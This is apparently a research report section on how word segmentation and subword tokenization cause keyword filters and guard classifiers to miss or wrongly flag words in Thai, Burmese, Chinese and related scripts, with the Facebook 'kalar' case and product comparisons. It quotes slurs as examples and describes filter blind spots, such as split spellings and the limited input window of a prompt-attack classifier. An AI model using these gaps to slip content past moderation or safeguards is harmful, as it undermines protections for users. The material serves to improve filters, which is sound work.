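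Both kinds of error occur in Japanese. The insult *baka* ("idiot") can be written in katakana (バカ) or hiragana (ばか). WB13 keeps katakana together, so a whole-word search for バカ correctly ignores バカンス (*bakansu*, "vacation") but misses バカヤロー (*bakayarō*, "you idiot"). No rule joins hiragana, so a whole-word search for ばか matches inside ばかり (*bakari*, "only"), a very common word.

The default rules can also cause misses in languages with spaces. They treat French *l'idiot* ("the idiot") as a single piece because of its apostrophe, so a search for *idiot* misses it. The Consortium suggests an extra rule for French and Italian that breaks between an apostrophe and a vowel. In English, a search for "idiot" finds "idiot-proof" because the Consortium deliberately left hyphens out of the definition of a word. The same search misses "idiot2" and "\_idiot\_", and many chat programs use underscores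 to mark italics.

### Dictionary segmentation in ICU

The Unicode Consortium describes a way to combine the rules with a dictionary. When the program reaches a Thai character, it stops applying the general rules and hands the whole run of Thai text to a separate Thai program, which returns the boundaries. ICU (International Components for Unicode), a widely used open-source library, has such programs for several scripts. In a version of the source code with an IBM copyright notice for 2006–2014, the Thai program works like this:

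1. If the run has four code points or fewer, leave it undivided.
2. Find every dictionary word that starts at the current position. If there is only one, accept it.
3. If there are several, try them from longest to shortest. Accept the first one that two more dictionary words can follow, or that reaches the end of the run sooner with the help of one more word. If the longest word itself reaches the end, accept it at once.
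4. If none qualifies, settle for a candidate that one dictionary word can follow, or failing that, the longest candidate.
5. Move to the end of the accepted word and repeat.

English without spaces shows why the program looks three words ahead. In "themeetingended", the dictionary words at the start are "theme", "them" and "the". "Theme" leaves "etingended" and "them" leaves "eetingended", neither of which starts with a dictionary word. "The" can be followed by "meeting" and "ended", so the program accepts it. A program that always took the longest word would have chosen "theme" and found no word to follow it.

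The program can still divide text wrongly when it looks three words ahead, because it stops at the first candidate that works and never revises an accepted word. It would divide "theyouthevent" into "they out he vent" instead of "the youth event". Thai ตากลม can mean "round eyes" (ตา / กลม) or "exposed to the wind" (ตาก / ลม). The program tries the longer first word, ตาก, finds that ลม completes the run, and stops. It will divide any run that consists only of these five letters this way, even in a conversation about eyes, so a whole-word search for กลม ("round") will fail.

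Keyword lists are especially hard for dictionary methods because they are full of slang, names and newly coined insults that a general dictionary may lack. When no dictionary word starts at the current position, IBM's code scans ahead to the next plausible place where one does and treats everything it skipped as a single word. This often helps a filter, because the program may isolate an unknown insult exactly if the words on both sides of it are in the dictionary.

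But if the preceding word has only one or two code points, such as ไป ("go") or มา ("come"), the program usually attaches the unknown string to it. Whole-word matching then misses the insult because there is no boundary before it. The program doesn't attach an unknown string if its first three or more characters also begin a dictionary word.

Two smaller features of the code can cause misses even when every word is in the dictionary. Thai writers use the sign ๆ to repeat a word, and the program attaches this sign to the word before it. เด็กๆ ("children") becomes one unit, so a whole-word search for เด็ก ("child") misses it. The program also never divides short runs, such as the four code points of the message กูมา ("I'm coming"), so a whole-word search for กู, a rude word for "I", misses that message.

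The code uses the same three-word lookahead and length thresholds for Lao and Burmese. Filter developers can work around these features, for example by removing ๆ before matching, but they first have to know the features exist.

### The "kalar" removals in Myanmar

Facebook's removal of posts containing the Burmese slur *kalar* shows how these choices affect people. On May 29, 2017, Rappler, a Philippine news site, reported that Facebook had temporarily shut out dozens of users in Myanmar after they posted the word. One of them, Yarzar Soe-Oo, had joked the week before about eating bean soup (*kalar pal hin*) while sitting in a chair (*kalar htaing*). Aung Kaung Myat could not post for 24 hours after writing that Facebook was deleting posts with the word. According to Frontier Myanmar's *Facebook ‘ban’ of anti-Muslim slur sparks outcry*, about 1,400 people expressed interest in a protest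 called "We own Kalar". EFF's *Who Owns a Word?* dates the ban to 2007, evidently by mistake, since it is dated May 2017 and retells the same bean soup story.

In Burmese script the slur is ကုလား. The table shows the results of applying the matching methods to four texts that contain exactly this string. The last is the two-word question *ku la*. The two right-hand columns show the results if a dictionary program has found the words correctly and kept each compound whole.

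| Text | Substring matching | Whole word, Unicode default rules | Whole word, correct words | Word lookup, correct words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ကုလား, the slur | match | match | match | match |
| ကုလားထိုင်, "chair" | match | match | no match | no match |
| ကုလားပဲ, "split pea" | match | match | no match | no match |
| ကု / လား, "cure?" | match | match | match | no match |

Burmese letters aren't in ALetter, so under the default rules whole-word matching is no better than substring matching. Finding the correct words prevents the false alarms for "chair" and "split pea", but whole-word matching still flags *ku la*. There are boundaries before *ku* and after *la*, so the string between them meets the Unicode definition of a whole-word match. Only looking up each word separately avoids this false alarm, but a program that prefers long words may well segment the string as the slur if the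 slur is in its dictionary.

Zin Win Htet, a user quoted by Global Voices, suggested that Facebook also check the neighbouring text, so that "chair" and "split pea" would pass. In a regular expression engine that can test what follows a match, a simple version is `ကုလား(?!ထိုင်|ပဲ)`, which matches the slur unless the rest of "chair" or "split pea" comes next. This would have allowed Yarzar Soe-Oo's joke about the chair, but it would also miss some insults. ပဲ means "bean" but is also a common particle meaning "just" or "only", so ကုလားပဲ can mean "just a *kalar*", and the exception for split peas would let that insult through. A reader can easily tell the two meanings apart from the rest of the sentence, which the pattern doesn't check.

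Zin Win Htet also wrote the slur with the symbols @# in the middle. Global Voices did not explain why, but a filter that looks for exact matches would miss this spelling. Global Voices expected nationalists to adopt other new spellings, as users of Chinese social networks have done. Posts in the Zawgyi encoding could have escaped a list written in Unicode even if their writers did not intend to evade it.

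Facebook may not have used substring matching at all, since its own accounts describe a process that starts with users' reports. According to Rappler, a spokeswoman said Facebook's teams handled millions of pieces of reported content each week and sometimes made mistakes. Allan wrote that reviewers judged reported posts, and that over the previous two months Facebook had deleted about 66,000 posts a week that were reported as hate speech. Facebook was then only experimenting with automatic filters for the most obviously toxic comments, and Allan thought it was a long way from being able to rely on them for hate speech.

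The removed question about doctors is the best evidence for string matching, because someone who reads Burmese would be unlikely to mistake it for an insult. But users were also posting harmless sentences containing the string to test whether Facebook would remove them, and other users may have reported some of these posts. Facebook may also have used a program to flag posts and had people decide whether to remove them. If so, those people either had too little context or followed the rule too literally.

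Allan said that Facebook had got the policy right after further examination, but he gave no figures and expected the word to remain a long-term challenge. The removals also did harm that false alarm rates don't measure. WIRED's *How Facebook’s Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar* reported that users blamed the removals on members of the local tech community, who had been helping Facebook find dangerous posts. A company that loses such helpers will probably miss more hate speech later.

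By 2022 Meta was choosing words more carefully. According to its *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* (2022), regional teams study how people use a word locally, what it means and how common it is on the company's platforms before it goes on a list. This helps identify slurs but doesn't solve the matching problem, since *kalar* was a slur in 2017 and would have belonged on a careful list too.

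### Matching options in current products

Operators of chat services and AI systems usually choose between substring and whole-word matching in a settings menu or a line of code. The defaults differ between products, even within one company. Google Cloud's *Dialogflow CX V3 API*, the documentation for a chatbot-building tool, lists substring matching as the default for banned phrases, so that "foo" matches "afoobar". The alternative compares the phrase with the text word by word. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience v1beta API* describes a newer product for customer service agents, which offers substring matching, regular expressions and matches surrounded by "word delimiters". The documentation does not define these delimiters, and an operator in Thailand would need that definition because Thai is written without spaces between words.

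Discord's *Auto Moderation* is more precise. A keyword without an asterisk matches only a full word or phrase with whitespace around it, which will miss most uses of a listed word in Thai or Chinese. Asterisks on both sides turn on substring matching. An asterisk at the end matches any word that starts with the keyword, which suits Korean, where particles follow the noun. The entry 책\* matches 책을, "book" with its object particle, but it also matches 책상 ("desk") and 책임 ("responsibility"), so a Korean moderator who adds the asterisk to reduce misses will get more false alarms. Discord lets moderators add exceptions to a rule, much as Zin Win Htet proposed for Burmese.

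Stream, which sells moderation software, keeps substring matching off by default, and customers can turn it on for individual filters. According to Microsoft's *Use blocklists*, a regular expression on an Azure OpenAI blocklist can have up to 1,000 characters. That is enough for the Burmese pattern above with dozens more exceptions, if Microsoft's engine supports that kind of pattern.

| Product | Ways to match | Default |
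|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, Dialogflow CX | substring, word | substring |
| Discord | whole word, start of word, end of word, anywhere | whole word |
| Stream | whole word, substring, regular expression | substring matching off |
| TrueFoundry | whole word, or also inside words | whole word |

Software can also choose the method by language. *bsky-sdk 0.1.24*, a programming library for the social network Bluesky, includes code that hides posts containing words a user has muted. The code normally looks for words, but switches to substring matching for Japanese, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese. According to a comment in the code, these languages either don't use spaces or don't use them in a way that suits word-based filtering.

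This fix is sensible and simple, but it has gaps. Lao, Khmer and Burmese aren't on the list, although they have the same problem as Thai. The function also takes the post's language as an input, so a Thai post with the wrong language label probably gets the wrong method. For Vietnamese, switching to substring matching may do more harm than good. The Vietnamese word *ngu* ("stupid") is a single syllable with spaces around it, so whole-word matching would find it. Substring matching also finds it in *nguy hiểm* ("dangerous") and, if the program ignores capital letters, in Nguyễn, the most common Vietnamese surname.

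When a muted-word feature matches a word by mistake, it only hides a post from one user who asked for the filter. The same mistake in a filter that removes posts or blocks prompts affects everyone who writes the word, so operators of these filters have reason to be more cautious with substring matching than Bluesky's developers needed to be.

AWS instead limits its word filters to English, French and Spanish. The filters come with an optional list of profanities that AWS keeps updating. AWS warns that its guardrails "are ineffective with languages that aren't supported" and strongly recommends that customers test the languages they intend to use.

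The difficulty of matching words in text without spaces doesn't explain this limit well, because the word filters also don't support German, Italian or Portuguese, which put spaces between words. The filter for sensitive information, such as personal data, supports 17 languages, including Chinese and Japanese. The Standard tier's "denied topics" feature, which blocks subjects that the customer describes, even supports Lao. AWS defines a supported language as one for which it has at least tested the underlying models, so the short list for word filters may simply reflect limited testing.

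AWS also does not explain how its "exact match" handles a Thai entry. If the filter requires boundaries at spaces, it will miss the word in most sentences. If it compares substrings, it will find the word but also match inside longer ones. A customer can find out by adding หนัง ("film") to the list and sending two test prompts, one about watching a film and one about reading a book (หนังสือ).

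## Where people and segmentation programs disagree about words

When a program splits Thai or Chinese text into words, its boundaries can differ from a reader's for two reasons. Sometimes readers agree on a boundary and the program puts it somewhere else, which a better program can fix. In other cases readers disagree with each other, so there is no correct answer, and someone has to decide what counts as a word. Segmentation scores combine both kinds of disagreement, so it is hard to tell from a score how many keywords a filter will miss.

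### Strings with two readings

The Thai string รอบอก means "chest measurement" when divided as รอบ / อก and "wait to tell" when divided as รอ / บอก. *khammoon* uses the string in two sentences, one about measuring someone for a shirt and one about nobody coming to tell a person something. Thai readers can tell from the context which meaning is right, but a program given only the string cannot. Two programs divide ตากลม ("round eyes" or "exposed to the wind") differently. ICU's dictionary method produces "exposed to the wind". *LATTE-WordSeg-Lite* (Chay-intr, Viriyayudhakorn and Theeramunkong, 2026) describes a newer program that ranks "round eyes" first and "exposed to the wind" third.

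One of these strings, ทำลาย, is a single word when it means "destroy" and two words, ทำ / ลาย, when it means "make a pattern". A filter that lists ทำลาย as "destroy" could therefore block one of *khammoon*'s examples, a harmless sentence about cutting paper and making a star pattern. As with the Burmese question *ku la*, dividing the sentence correctly prevents this only if the filter looks up each word separately.

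In Chinese, 花生長 can mean "flowers grow" (花 / 生長) or "peanuts grow" (花生 / 長). Such cases are fairly rare. *A corpus of Chinese word segmentation agreement* (Tsang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 3.6% of character strings can be divided in ways that give entirely different meanings.

Much more often, the meaning is clear but the number of words isn't. English has a few cases like this, such as "video game" and "videogame", but Thai has many. According to *khammoon*, น้ำตก ("waterfall") feels like one word and น้ำดื่ม ("drinking water") like two, although both consist of "water" and a verb.

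### How far Chinese readers agree

Sproat, Shih and colleagues (1994), in *A Stochastic Finite-State Word-Segmentation Algorithm for Chinese*, asked six native speakers, three from Taiwan and three from mainland China, to divide 100 sentences into words. For each pair of speakers, they treated one person's division as the standard, computed the precision and recall of the other's, and averaged the two scores. Agreement ranged from 0.69 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.76. The researchers' own program agreed with the speakers at 0.75 on average, and a simple program that always took the longest dictionary word reached 0.73. By this measure, both programs were about as close to the speakers as the speakers were to each other. Sproat and colleagues concluded that a claim of 99% accuracy means nothing without a clear definition of accuracy.

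The instructions probably lowered the agreement. The speakers had to mark every place where they might plausibly pause when reading aloud, and people can pause in different places even if they agree on what the words are.

Tsang and colleagues had 80 Hong Kong readers mark word boundaries in 500 sentences, with 20 readers for each sentence. On average, 92% of readers made the same choice at a given position. This score can't fall below 50%, and it includes many positions inside words where almost nobody would put a boundary, so it isn't comparable with 0.76. At 9% of positions the majority was 70% or less, and about 85% of sentences contained at least one such position. These disagreements seem to affect reading too, since readers in separate eye-tracking data looked slightly longer at words with disputed boundaries.

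In 301 of the disputed cases, one noun modified another, as in 科學教育 ("science education"). In another 243, a small grammatical element stood next to a longer word. Readers split evenly over whether 我的 ("my") is one word or two.

China has a national standard for word segmentation, but ordinary readers don't follow it. In *Do Chinese Readers Follow the National Standard Rules for Word Segmentation* (2013), Liu, Li and colleagues had 142 students in Beijing divide sentences into words. The standard treats auxiliary words such as 的 as separate words, but the students put a boundary before them only 31% of the time. They usually attached these words to the preceding text.

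Chinese had no term for "word" until the concept arrived from the West in the early 20th century, according to *New Perspectives on Serialism and Parallelism in Oculomotor Control During Reading*, so it is not surprising that readers disagree about where words begin and end. This is a problem for filters because the moderators who write keyword lists may also divide text differently from the segmentation program. For example, a moderator may enter a noun and its particle as one word, while the program follows a published standard that always separates them. A filter that looks up single words will then never find the entry.

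### Near-perfect agreement with explicit rules

People agree much more closely if they have detailed rules. The guideline in *khammoon* defines the smallest meaningful units of Thai and includes 151 worked examples. One rule divides a string if another word can replace one of its parts. The rule divides มือถือ ("mobile phone", literally "hand-hold") because "gun" can replace "hold" to make มือปืน ("gunman"). Three trained annotators independently applied the guideline to 400 texts from each of two collections.

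| | General texts (BEST) | Instructions and answers (Wangchan) |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.986 | 0.991 |
| Average length in characters | 200 | 830 |
| Texts that all three divided identically | 60.5% | 45.5% |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement. It is calculated over single positions, and one disputed position is enough to make a whole text differ, so kappa can be this high even when only about half the texts have identical results.

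The two figures can be connected with a short calculation. About 23% of positions in the BEST texts have a boundary. Two people who placed boundaries at random at that rate would disagree at

$$2 \times 0.23 \times 0.77 \approx 35\%$$

of positions. A kappa of 0.986 means that actual disagreement was 1.4% of this, so any two annotators differed at about 0.5% of positions. When one annotator differs from the other two, two of the three pairs disagree. The share of positions with any dispute is therefore half as large again, about 0.75%, or 1.5 positions in a text of 200 characters. The same calculation gives about 3.6 disputed positions in an average Wangchan text.

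If these disputes were spread at random over texts of equal length, only about 22% of the BEST texts and 3% of the Wangchan texts would have been identical. The real figures are far higher, so the disputes must be concentrated in some texts. Differences in length explain part of this. Another likely reason is that a disputed word often recurs in the same text. The annotators disagreed mainly over particular kinds of strings, such as brand names, abbreviations and compounds from Pali and Sanskrit.

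The high kappa shows that people can apply the rules consistently, but the rules may not match what Thai speakers regard as words. Many speakers would probably call "mobile phone" one word.

### Twelve Thai programs on seven test sets

Other Thai corpora use different rules for dividing text into words. การทำงาน (*kanthamngan*, "working") is usually one word in VISTEC, a corpus of social media posts. It is two words in ORCHID, which consists of technical papers, and three in BEST and *khammoon*.

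In November 2026, Chay-intr and colleagues published a benchmark that shows how much these differences matter. Earlier scores for Thai segmentation programs were hard to compare because researchers had used different files and scoring methods. Word F1 counts a word as correct only if both its start and its end are right, while boundary F1 counts each boundary separately. The same DeepCut output on one test set gets a word F1 of 80.4, 83.1 or 84.0, depending on how the scorer treats spaces and averages across lines. The benchmark applies the same scoring to twelve systems on seven test sets.

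The researchers also developed one of the systems, LATTE-WordSeg-Lite, which can divide text into compounds, words or smaller units. The table gives its word F1 with the setting that suits each test set, alongside the scores of three other programs. DeepCut is a neural network trained on BEST, and newmm uses a dictionary. An asterisk means that the system was trained on most of the test lines.

| Test set | Kind of text | LATTE-WordSeg-Lite | DeepCut | khammoon | newmm |
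|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUD | encyclopedia, general corpus | 90.3 | 85.5 | 85.5 | 69.6 |
| PUD | news, encyclopedia | 86.2 | 85.6 | 79.9 | 68.0 |
| WS160 | social media | 88.3 | 83.1 | 82.9 | 73.4 |
| VISTEC | social media | 92.8 | 80.1 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| BEST | four genres | 87.0 | 97.5\* | 82.2\* | 69.1 |
| ORCHID | technical papers | 79.8 | 76.7 | 68.0 | 79.2 |
| khm | instructions | 98.4 | 82.8 | 98.3 | 60.2 |

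The programs do best on text divided by the rules they learned. DeepCut scores 97.5 on BEST and at most 85.6 elsewhere, and khammoon scores 98.3 on its own test set but 68.0 on ORCHID. The dictionary program newmm has the lowest average of the twelve systems, but it beats DeepCut on ORCHID, where the annotators kept long compounds whole, as dictionaries do. The clearest evidence is LATTE-WordSeg-Lite's score on khm, which rises from 71.5 to 98.4 when it switches from compounds to the smallest units. The program and the text are the same in both cases, so the choice of unit accounts for the entire difference.

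A program can also score higher when its training data includes lines from the test. The researchers trained one model on 993 social media posts that included nearly all of WS160, and it scored 97.3 on WS160. When they removed the overlapping lines and a small development set, the score fell to 88.0. The effect was much smaller on VISTEC, where a program called OSKut scored 92.4 on lines from its training data and 90.4 on other lines. Overlap also explains little of DeepCut's lead on BEST. DeepCut scored 96% on the new test lines, while an earlier paper using the same scoring reported 93% on BEST's official test set, which was not in DeepCut's training data.

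Social media posts are closest to what a content filter reads, and the benchmark doesn't show that slang and typing errors make them much harder to segment. newmm does better on both social media sets than on news and encyclopedia text. DeepCut does somewhat worse, but slang may not be the reason, because VISTEC keeps compounds whole and DeepCut divides them. WS160 is also very small, with only 160 lines.

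A program with a high word score can still make errors in most lines of text. LATTE-WordSeg-Lite scores 90.3 on TUD but divides only 39% of the lines entirely correctly. The Thai scores are only a rough guide to performance on Lao, Khmer and Burmese, which have their own dictionaries and corpora.

### Competing standards in Chinese

Chinese segmentation programs have long scored above 95%, but only when the training and test data follow the same standard. *Adversarial Multi-Criteria Learning for Chinese Word Segmentation* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2017) gives the example "Yao Ming reaches the final". The Penn Chinese Treebank divides it into three words (姚明 / 进入 / 总决赛), while Peking University's PKU corpus divides it into five, because it separates "Yao" from "Ming" and splits "final" in two. *Toward Fast and Accurate Neural Chinese Word Segmentation with Multi-Criteria Learning* (2019)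 reports average word lengths from 1.42 to 1.68 characters across ten datasets, though part of that range comes from differences in the texts.

In *RethinkCWS*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of mismatched segmentation standards. They trained the same kind of neural network on each of seven corpora and tested it on all seven. A network trained on a different corpus had an F1 8.5% lower on average than one trained on the test corpus itself, with losses ranging from 2% to 16%. (The paper's average of 7.3% includes the seven pairings of a corpus with itself, where the loss is zero.)

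Genre differs between these corpora too, but a test on posts from the Chinese network Weibo suggests that the standard matters more. Yao and Huang (2015), in *Combine CRF and MMSEG to Boost Chinese Word Segmentation in Social Media*, annotated the posts using the standard of Microsoft Research's MSR corpus. Their program scored 97.3 when trained on MSR and 86.4 when trained on PKU, although both corpora consist mainly of newspaper text. Adding PKU to the MSR training data reduced the score to 94.2. MSR's larger size may explain a little of the gap, but it can't explain why extra data made the program worse.

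Annotators don't always follow their own standard either. In *State-of-the-art Chinese Word Segmentation with Bi-LSTMs*, Ma, Ganchev and Weiss (2018) examined 104 errors by their program and attributed 34 to inconsistent annotation. For example, annotators had split 建筑系 ("Department of Architecture") in one place and kept it whole in another, although the surrounding words were identical.

Other errors were real mistakes. The program divided the phrase for a bank's county branch (银行 / 县支行) as if it meant a branch in a county named "Bank" (银行县 / 支行), which any Chinese reader would see is wrong. A filter with 银行 ("bank") on its list would miss the word here because the program put no boundary after it.

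### From segmentation errors to missed keywords

If a program leaves out one boundary and runs two words together, that is one error in boundary F1 but three in word F1, because both correct words are missing and the program has produced one wrong word. In an example from Chay-intr and colleagues, newmm finds six of seven boundaries in a Thai line and makes no false cuts, for a boundary F1 of 92.3 but a word F1 of only 82.4. A filter would fail to match two of the line's nine words, or 22%.

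In general, let $r$ be the probability that a program finds a given word boundary. Let $f$ be the probability that it makes a false cut at a given place inside a word, and let $k$ be the number of characters in a listed word. If errors are independent, the chances of finding the word are

$$\text{whole-word matching:}\quad r^2$$

$$\text{word lookup:}\quad r^2(1-f)^{k-1}$$

The second formula has an extra factor because word lookup also fails if there is a cut inside the word.

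*khammoon* reports $r$ for several programs on 2,000 Thai documents, with the smallest meaningful units as the standard.

| Program | Boundaries found ($r$) | Listed words found ($r^2$) | Listed words missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| newmm | 68.7% | 47% | 53% |
| DeepCut | 87.5% | 77% | 23% |
| Large language model with the guideline | 94.8% | 90% | 10% |
| khammoon | 99.3% | 99% | 1% |

These miss rates apply to a list of the smallest units. With a list of longer words, newmm would do better than it does in the table, because most of the boundaries it "misses" are inside compounds that it keeps whole by design.

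How the choice of unit affects a filter depends on which word the filter lists. The results below are for ทำงาน (*thamngan*, "to work") and งาน (*ngan*, "work" or "job"), two harmless words inside การทำงาน ("working").

| Division of the text | "To work", whole-word matching | "To work", word lookup | "Job", either method |
|---|---|---|---|
| การทำงาน (VISTEC) | no match | no match | no match |
| การ / ทำงาน (ORCHID) | match | match | no match |
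| การ / ทำ / งาน (BEST, khammoon) | match | no match | match |

Smaller units help whole-word matching find listed words inside compounds, but they also cause false alarms. The rules in *khammoon* divide หนังสือ ("book") into หนัง and สือ. A filter that lists หนัง ("film") would then flag a post about reading books, even if the program followed the rules perfectly. An operator who picks a segmentation program is therefore choosing between more misses and more false alarms, perhaps without realizing it.

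For this reason, a segmentation score can make a program look worse for filtering than it is. A filter only needs the program to segment a listed word the same way wherever it appears, even if the corpus segments it differently, and F1 doesn't measure that consistency. If a program always cuts an insult into two pieces, whole-word matching still finds it. Word lookup also finds it if the operator stores the entry as the same two pieces and looks for them in sequence.

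In another way, the scores are too optimistic, because they average over all words, and most words are more common than the slang and new insults on keyword lists. Ma and colleagues' Chinese segmentation program had an overall F1 of 96 to 98 on seven datasets, but it found only 71% to 90% of the words that weren't in its training data. It often split these words into familiar parts. Whole-word matching can still find a keyword that has been split this way, but word lookup can't.

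The assumption that errors are independent is also unrealistic. When the language model in the table divided a development set, 20 strings accounted for 39% of the boundaries it missed inside Thai text. A filter is therefore likely to find some listed words nearly every time and miss others nearly every time. An average miss rate of 10% could mean that one in ten listed insults gets through in almost every post that contains it, and people trying to evade the filter would soon learn which insults it misses.

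### Segmentation scores and safety

The texts in this section's segmentation benchmarks are labelled for word boundaries but not for harm, so they can't be used to calculate a filter's miss rate or false alarm rate. To measure both, researchers could run one keyword list several times over the same set of posts labelled for harm, changing only the segmentation program.

*khammoon* includes a similar experiment on two tasks unrelated to safety. The researchers trained small neural networks on the output of different segmentation programs, with ten training runs per program, and kept everything else the same. One task was sorting restaurant reviews into five sentiment classes, and the other was finding names in sentences.

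| Input to the network | Review accuracy | F1 for finding names |
|---|---|---|
| single characters | 0.349 | 0.675 |
| newmm | 0.423 | 0.727 |
| DeepCut | 0.425 | 0.666 |
| AttaCut | 0.424 | 0.658 |
| khammoon | 0.434 | 0.719 |

For the reviews, all four segmentation programs worked clearly better than splitting the text into single characters, but the differences between the programs were too small to be statistically significant. A toxicity classifier also judges a text as a whole, so the choice of program may matter little for it too.

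Finding names is more like keyword filtering because the network has to locate particular strings, and the choice of segmentation program changed the results by up to seven points. newmm did best, although it had the lowest average in the Thai benchmark. The researchers suggest that its boundaries may fit the name labels more closely. If so, an operator would do better to test programs on the filter's own keyword list than to pick the one with the highest segmentation score.

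## Subword tokens in trained classifiers and guard models

Trained classifiers and guard models don't need a segmentation program. Chay-intr and colleagues point out that large language models process Thai directly as subword tokens. The tokenizer has no list of Thai words. Most tokenizers still aren't independent of language, because they begin with a split based on spaces and letters, which suits some scripts much better than others.

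### Learning and applying a vocabulary

Most current language models use a method called byte-pair encoding. Before training the model, developers run a program over a large collection of text:

1. Split the text into chunks with a fixed pattern, usually at spaces and punctuation.
2. Divide each chunk into single characters or bytes. These form the starting vocabulary.
3. Count every pair of neighbouring pieces inside the chunks, and merge the most frequent pair into a new token.
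4. Repeat step 3 until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, often more than 100,000 entries.

Suppose a tiny collection contains "the" six times, "hen" four times and "then" three times.

| Merge | Pair counts | New token | The three words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h+e 13, t+h 9, e+n 7 | he | t he, he n, t he n |
| 2 | t+he 9, he+n 7 | the | the, he n, the n |
| 3 | he+n 4, the+n 3 | hen | the, hen, the n |

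If the developers stop here, the vocabulary has seven entries: four letters and three merged tokens. To divide new text, the tokenizer makes the same merges in the same order, so it always divides "then" into "the" and "n", although "t" and "hen" would spell the same word. The word "ten" contains none of the merged pairs, so it stays as three letters.

This vocabulary has no entry for the *p* in "pen". Some tokenizers replace anything they can't represent with a single "unknown" token, so two different insults in an unsupported script could look identical to a classifier. Others include all 256 possible bytes in their starting vocabulary. UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, uses one byte for an English letter and three for a letter or vowel sign in Hindi, Thai, Lao, Khmer or Burmese. A byte-level tokenizer can therefore represent any character, but a rare character in one of these scripts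 may take three tokens.

Merging bytes can also produce tokens that contain parts of characters. *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's vocabulary has 874 tokens that cross from one character into the next, and that a tokenizer trained on Thai had 42,831 tokens that mixed whole and partial characters. All Thai letters begin with one of only two pairs of bytes, so a frequent byte sequence can easily start in the middle of one letter and end in the middle of another.

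### Spaces and letters in the initial split

Merges never cross from one chunk into another. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, use this to derive a lower limit on the number of tokens. If the pattern divides a text $s$ into $|P(s)|$ chunks and the tokenizer produces $|T(s)|$ tokens, then

$$|T(s)| \ge |P(s)|$$

whatever text the developers train on and however large they make the vocabulary.

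The pattern in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, treats an unbroken series of letters as a word. Unicode doesn't class combining marks as letters, so the pattern splits Hindi, Nepali and Thai words at their vowel signs, much as Python's whole-word patterns do. Alibaba's Qwen3 model family uses a newer pattern that also accepts only letters but allows one other character before them, so a vowel sign can join the consonant after it but not the one it belongs to. The patterns in GPT-4o and Qwen3.5 include combining marks in words.

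| Pattern | Chunks in नेपाली (*nepālī*, "Nepali") | Chunks in อ่านหนังสือ ("read books") |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 | 7 |
| Qwen3 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 1 | 1 |

Regmi and colleagues first noticed the problem when their own tokenizer used about 4.4 tokens per Nepali word. They assumed it needed more Nepali training text, but adding some made no difference. They then trained pairs of tokenizers that differed only in whether the pattern counted combining marks as well as letters. With equal amounts of Nepali and English training text, the letters-only tokenizer used 4.78 tokens per Nepali word and the other used 1.58. Raising the Nepali share of the text from 5% to 95% changed the letters-only result by 1.7% and the other by 33.9%.

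The same change to the pattern reduced tokens per word by a factor of 2.5 in Hindi and 3.9 in Tamil. It made English tokenization about 2% less efficient, because Nepali or Tamil words took up some of the fixed-size vocabulary.

Regmi and colleagues classified 1,345 popular text-generation models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found that 63% had a letters-only pattern. Many of these models may only process English, where the pattern does no harm. Developers reuse tokenizers, so one pattern can affect many models. For example, *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025), a comparison of English and Bengali, covers ten models that share only four vocabularies.

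A better pattern doesn't always keep token counts low. DeepSeek-V3's pattern accounts for combining marks, but its tokenizer still needs 4.29 tokens per Nepali word. Regmi and colleagues attribute this to a lack of Devanagari text when the developers built the vocabulary.

In English, the initial split at spaces prevents a token from joining two words. Chinese has no spaces to split at, so the tokenizer can merge words that often occur together, such as 是一个 ("is a"), a single token in Qwen3. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a segmentation program on 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia entries and compared its word boundaries with the tokens of seven tokenizers. The share of word boundaries that fell inside a token ranged from 14% for Gemma to 25% for Hunyuan. A larger Chinese vocabulary doesn't necessarily reduce this share. Hunyuan has 45,131 Chinese tokens and Llama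 3 has 4,301, but their shares were almost equal.

### Tokens per word and the input window

The usual measure of how finely a tokenizer divides a language is the number of tokens per word:

$$\text{tokens per word} = \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of words separated by spaces}}$$

The table combines measurements from Regmi and colleagues for Nepali, *The African Language Tax* (2026) for English and Yoruba, and *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) for Odia, a language of eastern India with its own script. All three used sentences from FLORES, a collection of parallel translations.

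| Tokenizer | English | Yoruba | Nepali | Odia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.22 | 2.26 | 2.32 | – |
| Llama 3 and 3.1 | 1.23 | 2.89 | 3.76 | 16.78 |
| Mistral's Tekken | 1.26 | 3.01 | 3.17 | 18.18 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 1.23 | 3.00 | 4.29 | 7.61 |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | 1.25 | 2.93 | 6.57 | 13.60 |

Yoruba uses Latin letters and puts spaces between words, but it needs about twice as many tokens per word as English. The newer tokenizers of Llama 4 and Gemma 4 do only slightly better, at 2.64 and 2.55 tokens per word. Odia is an extreme case because Tekken uses roughly one token per byte, and an Odia word in these texts takes about 18 bytes.

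A model can read only a fixed number of tokens at once, called its input window. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a small classifier that detects attempts to manipulate a language model, has a window of 512 tokens. Meta trained the larger of its two versions on attacks in English and other languages, and recommends the smaller for developers who handle only English. Meta's documentation doesn't give the number of tokens per word, but with Llama 3.1's tokenizer, 512 tokens would hold about 416 words of English, 177 of Yoruba, 136 of Nepali or 31 of Odia. These figures somewhat exaggerate the gap, because Nepali and Odia attach endings to nouns where English uses separate words.

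Counting tokens per word makes no sense in unsegmented scripts such as Thai, Lao, Khmer and Burmese, so Regmi and colleagues calculated the minimum number of tokens per 100 characters that each pattern allows. The right-hand column uses the letters-only minimum to give the most text that could fit into 512 tokens.

| Language | Minimum tokens per 100 characters, GPT-2 pattern | Minimum if marks count as parts of words | Most characters in 512 tokens, GPT-2 pattern |
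|---|---|---|---|
| Khmer | 73.6 | 14.4 | 696 |
| Burmese | 63.9 | 8.4 | 801 |
| Lao | 39.7 | 6.7 | 1,290 |
| Thai | 37.4 | 4.1 | 1,369 |

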